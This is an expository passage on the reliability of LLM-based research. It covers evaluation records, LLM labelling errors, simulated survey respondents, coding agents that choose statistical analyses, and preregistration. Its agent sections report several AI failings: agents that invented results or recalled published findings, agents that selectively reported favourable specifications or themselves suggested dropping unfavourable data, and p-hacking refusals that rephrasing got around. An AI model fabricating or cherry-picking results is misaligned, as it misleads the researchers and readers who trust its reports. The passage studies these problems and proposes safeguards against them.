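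Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the meaning of the score, including whether higher is better. An optional file holds the individual prompts and responses. Converters translate the logs of the three harnesses into this format. By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

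Individual responses are especially useful because they let others re-score a test or find out why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models, compared the results with the official records, and found problems that a table of average scores would not have shown. On one reasoning task, Pythia's official responses were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text and some correct answers. On another task, the two runs used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows.

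A format can only store what evaluators report. On average across the 31 source formats in the database, only 23% of records gave the temperature, and the same share gave the token limit. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks such records for gaps, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases probably involve unusually popular models and benchmarks, so the figure may not apply to the rest.

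Berriche and colleagues go further and recommend a machine-readable "pipeline card" for every task that specifies the prompt, stop sequence, extractor, denominator and other settings. A complete card would have exposed most of the bugs in their audit. It would not settle whether an answer should get credit for naming a related hacking group. It also describes only the pipeline behind the published score, so an evaluator who tried 27 pipelines and published the best one could fill in every field correctly without mentioning the other 26.

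## Wrong conclusions from LLM labels and simulated respondents

Researchers who use an LLM as an instrument usually have no correct answers to check their conclusions against. Baumann and colleagues therefore used texts that people had already labelled. They ran each analysis once with the human labels and many times with LLM labels, and counted how often the LLM labels led to a different conclusion.

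### The LLM hacking study

The 37 labelling tasks came from 21 published data sets. One task was to classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Others concerned hate speech, humour or the tone of political advertisements. The researchers used 18 models: versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each task had five to seven prompts, some from earlier papers and some paraphrased by another LLM. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and left out combinations of model and prompt that gave unusable answers more than 1% of the time. They collected 13 million labels in total.

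They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compares two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. The test was a logistic regression:

logit(P(y = 1)) = α + βx

Here y is the label (1 for right-wing), x is the group (1 for Conservative), and the logit converts a probability to log odds. If β differs significantly from 0, the two parties use different shares of right-wing sentences. Baumann and colleagues treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct.

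Suppose that, according to the human labels, 60% of Conservative sentences and 40% of Labour sentences are right-wing, and that this difference is significant. The LLM labels can then lead to three kinds of error:

- **Type II error (a missed effect).** The LLM labels give 52% and 48%, and the difference is not significant.
- **Type S error (the wrong sign).** The LLM labels give 42% and 58%, a significant difference in the opposite direction.
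- **Type M error (the wrong magnitude).** The LLM labels give 55% and 45%, which is significant and in the right direction but only half as large.

A **Type I error**, or false positive, occurs when the human labels show no significant difference between the parties but the LLM labels do.

The study combines these errors into one measure of risk:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

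The Type I rate covers hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses where they do. Dividing by 2 gives both groups equal weight. Type M errors do not count towards the risk, because the researcher still reaches the right conclusion.

### How often the conclusions were wrong

The table shows the results for four of the models and for labels that the researchers assigned at random.

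| Source of labels | Risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest Llama model was barely more reliable than random labels. Random labels hide almost every real difference, but they rarely create a false one, because their errors fall equally on both groups. GPT-4o produced false positives about three times as often as random labels, which suggests its errors often differed between the groups.

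The risk also depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the human estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

A researcher who deliberately searched for a wrong answer would succeed much more often. Across all 18 models and every prompt, at least one configuration produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference. Where the human labels showed an effect, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its sign in 68.3%.

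Even with only the seven strongest models, which excludes the very small ones that a reviewer might question in some of those configurations, false positives were feasible for 69.7% of hypotheses, and hiding a real effect was feasible for 68.1%. Searching is also cheap. The researchers paid about $520 to run the two GPT models on all 37 tasks, including extra requests for the models to rate their own confidence.

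### Why accurate labels can mislead

An LLM can label most texts correctly and still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about how groups differ. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients. Some patients receive a new antibiotic and the rest receive an older drug. An annotator reads each patient's records for signs of a bad reaction. The new drug raises the log odds of a reaction by exactly 1.

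| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of patients wrong | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of reactions to the old one | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of reactions to the old one | 94% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the true difference between the drugs. Its errors are random, so they make the difference look smaller. The other two annotators' errors are concentrated in one group, and one of them makes the new drug look much safer than it is, while the other makes it look more dangerous. A researcher who compared only accuracy would see no reason to prefer either of these two.

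Baumann and colleagues found similar cases in real data. They measured label quality with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels. On one task, some configurations scored 93% but still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

They also found that the risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more. This is a weak test. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks with a measure of agreement had perfect agreement, which left little variation to compare.

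### What predicted a wrong conclusion

To find out when errors occur, Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to all 1.4 million conclusions from LLM labels. The table shows how much each predictor contributed to the explained variance.

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance from p = .05 | 10.2% |
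| The model's F1 score on the task | 7.7% |
| Solved examples in the prompt, and its level of detail | about 0.1% |

In the paper's summary, closeness to the significance threshold is described as the strongest predictor. That is true only if the 56.6% counts as closeness, but it measures whether there was an effect to miss. Closeness still matters a great deal, since the false positive rate approached 70% when the human labels gave a p-value just above .05. Errors also remained common far from the threshold, so a result from LLM labels can be wrong even when its p-value is very small.

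Together, the predictors in the regression explained only 15.4% of the variance in errors. The task therefore accounted for about 3% of the total variance and the F1 score for about 1%.

The regression's reported fit implies that only about 18% of all the conclusions were wrong, even with the small models included. This follows from the implied variance of the outcome (wrong or right), which is about 0.146 and corresponds to an 18% error rate. The headline figures, including the 31% risk, are higher because they give equal weight to every task, and to hypotheses with and without an effect. A researcher's risk could be well above or below 31%, depending on the task and on how many of the tested effects are real.

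Prompts can explain a tiny share of the variance even when a search easily finds a wrong answer, because the regression measured only whether certain types of prompt were better on average. Suppose each of five prompts gives the wrong conclusion for 20 of 100 hypotheses. No prompt is better than another, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance. But if each prompt fails on a different 20 hypotheses, someone who tries all five can get a wrong answer for every hypothesis. If the failures are independent, they can get one for about 67 of the 100.

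The regression also controlled for the F1 score, so it attributed any effect of a prompt on label quality to the score. That effect was substantial, as the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than 10 points on average.

### How far to trust the human reference

The conclusion from the human labels also depends on a significance test on a limited number of texts. Suppose people label 100 of 200 Conservative sentences and 80 of 200 Labour sentences as right-wing, a significant difference (p = .045). If a second annotator disagreed about just one of those 100 Conservative sentences, p would rise to .056 and the difference would no longer be significant. The study counts this loss of significance as a Type II error when an LLM's labels cause it, but new human labels could easily have the same effect.

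To see how many errors were of this kind, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the estimates of β from human and LLM labels differed significantly. Among the conclusions counted as wrong, the estimates differed significantly in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining 34% to 42%, the labels led to different verdicts but statistically compatible estimates. Some of those cases may still involve bias that the test was too weak to detect.

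In another check, the researchers estimated the probability that each effect exists in the wider population and recalculated the risk. The average risk stayed about the same because an increase in false positives offset a decrease in missed effects. The overall risk therefore depends little on treating the human verdict as certain. This check does not isolate the LLM's contribution, because human labels for the same limited set of texts would also lead to some wrong conclusions about the population.

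The feasibility results depend less on the reference, because two significant differences in opposite directions cannot both be right.

Just over half of the hypotheses came from automatic rules that split the texts by length, at random, or by whether they contained a certain word. One rule looked for the words that best separated the categories. Few social scientists would test such hypotheses, so the results are not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. But the tasks were probably easier than real ones, because they left out disputed texts.

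A study can avoid a noisy reference by using tasks with a known answer, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) does with 11 configurations. In one of its tasks, the label "Day 2" should appear half of the time, and a configuration counts as producing a false effect if at least 53% of its answers are "Day 2". This threshold is too low for small samples. The batched configurations have 100 items, and 100 fair coin flips would give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time.

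### Replacing human labels in published studies

All the models in the LLM hacking study date from 2024 or 2025. Risk fell as models became more capable, so a current frontier model would probably do better. But the gains were already slowing. Increasing the size of the Llama models from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered their risk by about 14 points, while increasing it from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered their risk by only 5.

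Yang and Wang tested eight somewhat newer open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. They replaced the human labels in two published studies with each model's labels and reran the original analyses.

Kim and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. Trained graders scored the children's essays, and by their scores the programme improved argumentative writing on social studies topics by 0.44 standard deviations. When LLMs scored the essays instead, the effect was positive and significant with all eight models, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 to 0.35 with Gemma 3.

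Random scoring errors could explain part of this drop, because they add variation to the scores and so shrink an effect measured in standard deviations. The larger gpt-oss model's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73. If the human scores were exact and the model's errors random, its estimate would be about 0.73 × 0.44 = 0.32. Gemma 3's correlation of 0.65 would give only 0.29, yet it produced the largest estimate of any model. Agreement with human graders was therefore a poor guide to which model would come closest to the original result.

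The other study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), examined economic news on Russian state television. It found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to attribute good news than bad news to Russian officials. Labels from the gpt-oss models also gave a significant difference in the same direction. Labels from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 led to the opposite conclusion, that reports were more likely to attribute bad news to officials.

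Gemma 3 and the larger gpt-oss model disagreed on half of the news fragments, so the category itself may be unclear. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also be wrong. A stronger model would make fewer plain mistakes, but the ambiguity would remain if the instructions don't define what counts as attributing news to an official.

The design of the studies may also explain why only one conclusion reversed. In the trial, children were randomly selected to take part in the programme, and children in both groups wrote the same kind of essay. Good and bad economic news differ in wording and subject, so a model could more easily make different errors in the two groups. Two studies are too few to test this explanation.

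### Simulated respondents

Some researchers have an LLM answer a survey in the role of a person with a given age, gender or political identity. The resulting data set is called a silicon sample, and companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics market such synthetic respondents. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much the configuration affects how closely silicon samples match real people.

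The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve (belief in a just world), and the other compares gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, simulated each person's answers. Cummins varied the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information in the prompt, and whether the model saw all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time. These choices gave 252 configurations.

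A silicon sample can resemble human data in different ways, so Cummins used three criteria.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Results across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: correlation between real and simulated scores on the just-world questionnaire | 1 is a perfect match | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Distribution: distance between real and simulated just-world scores | 0.05 between two halves of the human sample | 0.04 to 0.36 (middle 95%) |
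| Relationship: correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 in the human data | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A small change in settings could change the correlation substantially. At temperature 1, GPT-3.5 with detailed demographic information and one question at a time gave a correlation of 0.24 between the questionnaires, almost exactly the human value. With the other settings unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

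Some variation between configurations is inevitable with 85 simulated people. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.21, the average that Cummins found, chance alone would produce correlations from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 across the 232 usable configurations. The actual range was about twice as wide.

No configuration was best on every criterion, and those that ranked people better on the just-world questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the relationship between the two questionnaires. A configuration can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. For example, a model that based every answer on a person's politics might rank people fairly well on both questionnaires but make the two sets of scores far too similar. A program that drew answers at random from the human results would closely match their distribution but could not predict which people scored high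 or low.

Adding demographic detail involved a similar trade-off. Detailed profiles generally improved the ranking, but the seven configurations that most reliably reproduced the relationship used minimal or no demographic information. The best of them used none. Because the model received the same prompt for every person, this configuration cannot have succeeded by simulating differences between them.

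The human benchmark was also imprecise. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlation in one half differed from the correlation in the other by a median of 0.24. The silicon samples were off by 0.26, so they did almost as well as a small group of real people. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. A researcher who searched for a close match would almost always have found one.

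### Reworking a published silicon sample

Cummins then applied the same approach to a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, who had given GPT-3 all but one of a person's answers to a US election survey and asked it to predict the missing one. They measured how strongly each pair of variables, such as church attendance and vote choice, was associated in the human and the simulated data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of .72, which suggested that the model had captured much of the structure of public opinion.

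The reworking used 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, which differed in the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the style of the prompt, and how much information the model was given about each person. Thirteen configurations could not be analysed because models refused to predict characteristics such as race or gender. Among the other 53, the correlation with the human data ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Leaving out age, gender and race made all 66 usable and widened the range to .01–.86.

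Some of these choices are less arbitrary than others. Half of the configurations left out most of a person's political answers, which makes the task harder, although five of the ten best results came from this half. Refusals also left some configurations with few complete cases, and one with only six. Among configurations with at least 100 complete cases, the correlation still ranged from .23 to .78.

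The criteria conflicted here too. The configuration with a correlation of .84 beat the original study on that measure, but its associations were off by an average of .09, compared with .05 for the original study. It reproduced which associations were stronger or weaker, but not how strong they were. An author could call it better or worse than the original by choosing which number to report.

Researchers often show that an LLM reproduces some known human results and then use the model for related questions. Jessica Hullman argues in *Validating language models as study participants* that this does not justify replacing people with the model. Even small errors can bias an estimate if they are related to the variables under study, as in the simulated drug trial. The known results may also have been in the model's training data.

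Cummins's results support this caution. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information about each person worked best for the election survey. But at the same temperature and with full demographic information, it did better than only about a quarter of the configurations at reproducing the relationship between the two questionnaires.

Cummins also chose the best configuration using half of the human respondents and tested it on the other half. For the election survey, the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. For the two questionnaires, the chosen configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. With only about 42 people in each half, the human correlation changed from 0.17 to 0.36, so the near-perfect match in the first half was mostly luck.

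## AI agents that choose the analysis

In the studies described so far, people chose the prompts and the statistical tests, and the LLM supplied labels or answers. An analyst agent is an LLM agent that receives a data set and a question, then chooses, codes and runs the statistical analysis itself. Such agents are already common. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model read files, write code and run it. An agent may try dozens of specifications before its user sees any results.

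### Thousands of runs on the same data

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the many-analyst experiment with agents in place of human teams. The study used three data sets: the football red-card records, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long series of US election surveys. Each agent received one hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else, such as which observations to drop and which variables to adjust for.

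Four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, worked under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results and others had recalled the published finding instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs. Results still varied widely among the runs that passed, and on the election surveys they differed in the direction of the effect.

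The choice of model changed how often agents declared the hypothesis supported, especially on the red-card and programming data. The prompt also affected the results. The share of runs declaring support was higher with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than with the one that called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made little difference.

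The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts and more than half under the other two. These rejections narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. Its analyses may have been better, but the auditor may also have favoured its own way of analysing data.

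### How an assigned belief shapes a search

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect of belief alone. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, four disputed questions, such as whether coffee affects health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt assigned it one side's belief in a short paragraph, asked for a rigorous analysis, and did not mention p-hacking. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

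On the immigration question, agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report positive effects, while those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report negative ones. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures to break any link with people's attitudes. A smaller gap remained, so the agents' choices could produce a gap even when the data contained no real effect.

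In the logs, the two sides' results were almost identical in the first round and drew apart over the next nine. The agents then tended to report specifications with estimates closer to their assigned belief than their last-round average was. The measure of immigration was especially influential. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with a pro-immigration belief used the flow measure more often. The gradual divergence may explain why belief had so little effect on Bertran and colleagues' agents, which were not instructed to search for ten rounds.

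Miao and colleagues mapped the range of possible results by pooling the logs of agents given pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed an AI review for major methodological errors, and about 71% of these gave a negative estimate. Someone willing to choose among acceptable analyses could therefore have reached either conclusion.

Reviewers who read only the final report would have trouble noticing such a choice. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports across the four questions. Three human experts each judged a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The experts often disagreed, so the line between acceptable and flawed analyses was unclear.

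Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 2% of the logged specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Of the results that human teams reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from typical draws. Miao and colleagues consider this evidence of selective reporting. But human researchers may also choose from a different set of analyses than agents do. Adding agents with more extreme beliefs to the pool would also change every m-value.

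The effect of an assigned belief may have disappeared in newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected data file, because the published file had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 acceptable reports found a significant effect in the direction of the assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, none did.

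### Whether agents narrow the range of methods

If many researchers use the same few agents, their analyses could become more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same immigration question. The study ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the runs with the work of 20 of the 73 human teams. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342.

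The study measured the similarity of two specifications as the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median similarity was 0.70 among Codex's specifications and about 0.45 among both Claude Code's and the human teams', so by this measure only Codex narrowed the range of methods. However, the two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, and both rarely used the broadest samples of countries. A field that relied on these two agents could therefore lose some analyses that people would have tried, even though the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

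Alizadeh and colleagues tested two other prompts. In one, they assigned the agent an anti-immigration belief. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs declaring support | Codex runs declaring support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
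| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The instruction changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates. The average share of significantly negative estimates in a run rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias is in interpretation, not estimation. This is true of the full set of estimates, but an agent can p-hack by selectively reporting the same estimates.

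They also suggest that Claude Code reached the new verdicts by leaving out a rule for deciding when the evidence supports the hypothesis. The number of plans without such a rule rose from 9 to 12 of 20, too small a change to explain the result. By their figures, at least six of the eight runs that stated a rule also declared support.

### Requests for p-hacking

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, tested whether coding agents would p-hack on request. The agents sometimes refused, but rephrasing the request could get around the refusal. Miao and colleagues, summarising the evidence from this paper and from Bertran and colleagues, report that explicit prompting can lead agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a preferred result has only a modest effect.

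*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another noticed that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. In some sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping days with unfavourable results.

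Daley and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments extended after looking at the data.

Whether a model refuses to choose a finding for its statistical strength depends heavily on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food employment and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose on that basis in 97% of runs, while GPT-6.1-Sol never declined. But when asked instead for "one compelling, defensible finding" in data with no true effects, Sonnet 5.5 led with a significant result 74% of the time.

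### Significant findings in data with no effects

For that second test, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 or 12 months. The prompt encouraged the agent to explore outcomes and groups of participants, and to discuss the exploratory nature of its finding. The table shows how often each agent's main finding was significant, and how the agent reported those significant findings.

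| Agent | Main finding significant | Median number of tests reported | Opening gave a corrected p-value | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% | 35% |

An agent that tested each outcome once at both times would run 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of the trials. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol were well above this rate, probably because they also searched subgroups and alternative sets of control variables.

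The prompt invited a search, and all the agents except GPT-6-Luna nearly always corrected for multiple tests somewhere in the report, so these percentages don't mean that the agents lied. But the p-value an agent returned for its main finding was never the corrected one. Someone who copied the returned p-value into a paper as the result of a planned test would usually be reporting a false positive.

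The agents' own corrections are also unreliable. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on parts of the data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests and often chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. This is the forking-paths problem again, because a valid correction has to cover the analyses the agent would have chosen if the data had been different.

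### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues reset an AI agent and observe what it would have done with other data, which is impossible with a human researcher. Their method uses this to estimate how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and adjusts the p-value accordingly.

Suppose the agent selects an analysis and reports a p-value of u. Let p be the p-value that the same analysis gives on a random data set, and let S be the event that the agent selects this analysis. If there is no true effect and the analysis was fixed in advance, then Pr(p ≤ u) = u. But the agent reports the analysis only when it selects it, so the relevant probability is Pr(p ≤ u | S). By Bayes' rule,

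Pr(p ≤ u | S) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(S | p ≤ u) / Pr(S) = u × λ

where

λ = Pr(S | p ≤ u) / Pr(S)

The multiplier λ is how often the agent selects the analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the original one, divided by how often the agent selects it overall. The corrected p-value is u × λ, where u is the uncorrected p-value. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

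A simple case illustrates the formula. Suppose an agent selects an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. Without a true effect, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the agent selects the analysis half of the time. When p is at most u, the average selection probability is 1 − u/2. Dividing this by one half gives λ = 2 − u. Among the selected analyses, the false positive rate at the 5% level is therefore 0.05 × 1.95 = 9.75%, almost twice the intended rate.

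With a real agent, λ is unknown, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. They run the agent on the full data and save its analysis code and p-value, u.
2. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each. Subsamples with a p-value of u or less go into a favourable group, and the rest go into an unfavourable group.
3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups. After each new run has settled on an analysis, the agent compares it with the original. The two match if they use the same statistical model, population and outcome, and test the same hypothesis.
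4. They calculate the share of matches in the favourable group, a₁, and in the unfavourable group, a₀.

Step 2 never draws the same observation twice for one subsample, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour. The number of reruns in each group is up to the researcher, but a favourable data set would occur only with probability u if there were no effect. The overall chance of selection is therefore u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀, which gives

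corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the immigration data. They told GPT-6-Luna that a pro-immigration think tank wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123. Its log had described the comparison as a check that would not affect the choice of model. In the reruns, it selected the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is

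(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

so λ is about 2.42, and the finding remains significant. A p-value of 0.03 with the same λ would become 0.03 × 2.42 ≈ 0.07 and lose its significance. Strictly, λ has to be estimated again for each reported p-value, because u sets the boundary between the two groups. If the selection rates stayed at 15.8% and 6.4%, λ at 0.03 would be 2.36, and the corrected value would still be about 0.07.

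The m-value of this finding was 0.23, so it was not unusual among the analyses that agents ran on these data. The m-value compares a result with those of other analyses, while λ measures whether the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. In the minimum-wage study, λ was 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.053. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, λ was 1.00, which fits the model's refusal to choose by significance.

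In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the correction on data from three published experiments, using randomly assigned treatment labels that could have no effect, and the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials, while the corrected test detected it in 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The method also needs many reruns, with 640 for each data set to reach the 5.1% figure. Even then, the agent never selected its original analysis again in 19 of 99 cases, so there was nothing to estimate λ from.

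### What the correction cannot catch

The method assumes that the agent's selection behaviour is stable enough for λ to be about the same in a subsample as in the full data. This could fail because the subsamples are much smaller, often a tenth of the full size. An effect that the agent would notice in 2,000 observations may be indistinguishable from noise in 200, and the agent would then choose differently. More reruns would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the subsample λ more precise.

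The agent must also select the original analysis often enough to measure, which is less likely with a very open prompt. The observations, or groups of observations such as countries, must be independent, so the current method does not cover time series or spatial data.

Another assumption is that the agent's code works and that the agent describes its analysis correctly. An agent's written report can omit choices that appear in its code, which *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls "silent decisions". If two runs differ only in such a choice, the comparison may wrongly count them as the same analysis.

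The correction accounts only for selection, so the original test must be valid for an analysis fixed in advance. If the data contain biased LLM labels, the agent might choose the same analysis on every subsample. λ would then be 1, and the correction would leave a misleading p-value unchanged.

Finally, the researcher must write the prompt without looking at the results and not change it afterwards. A researcher who reads the first report, asks the agent to try another outcome and keeps the better answer adds a selection step that the reruns do not repeat. Running five prompts and reporting only the smallest p-value inflates false positives just as choosing among five ordinary tests does, even if each p-value is properly corrected. The reruns cannot include a person's judgement, though in principle they could include a script that chooses among the prompts by a fixed rule.

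## Preregistration of LLM studies and evaluations

Readers can't tell from a finished paper whether the researcher wrote a prompt before seeing any results and never changed it. Preregistration gives them a record to check. The researcher uploads the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the data, and the paper links to the plan. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the researcher fixes the analysis choices φ before the data y exist, so the test is T(y; φ) and its p-value has the usual meaning.

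Researchers may still depart from the preregistered plan or explore the data in unplanned ways, provided they say which results were planned. Readers can then treat an unplanned result as an idea to test in the next study.

Preregistration can't fix a bad measurement. If a model mistakes one newspaper's irony for hostility, it produces the same false difference between newspapers whether or not the prompt was registered. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, preregistration guards against hacking feasibility, because the researcher can no longer pick the configuration that gives the desired answer. It doesn't lower the hacking risk, which applies even to someone who picks a reasonable configuration without looking at the results, as a preregistered researcher does.

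### Evidence from research on people

Psychologists took up preregistration after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In the best-known replication project, which Vaccaro summarises, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

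The most striking evidence for preregistration comes from registered reports, where a journal reviews the study plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with standard articles and found that each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports, compared with 96% of the standard articles.

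This gap doesn't measure the effect of preregistration alone. Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, and researchers may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. Many registered reports are replications, which often fail whatever the format. Journals also commit to publishing registered reports before the results are known, so null results get published, whereas a journal can still reject an ordinary preregistered study for finding nothing.

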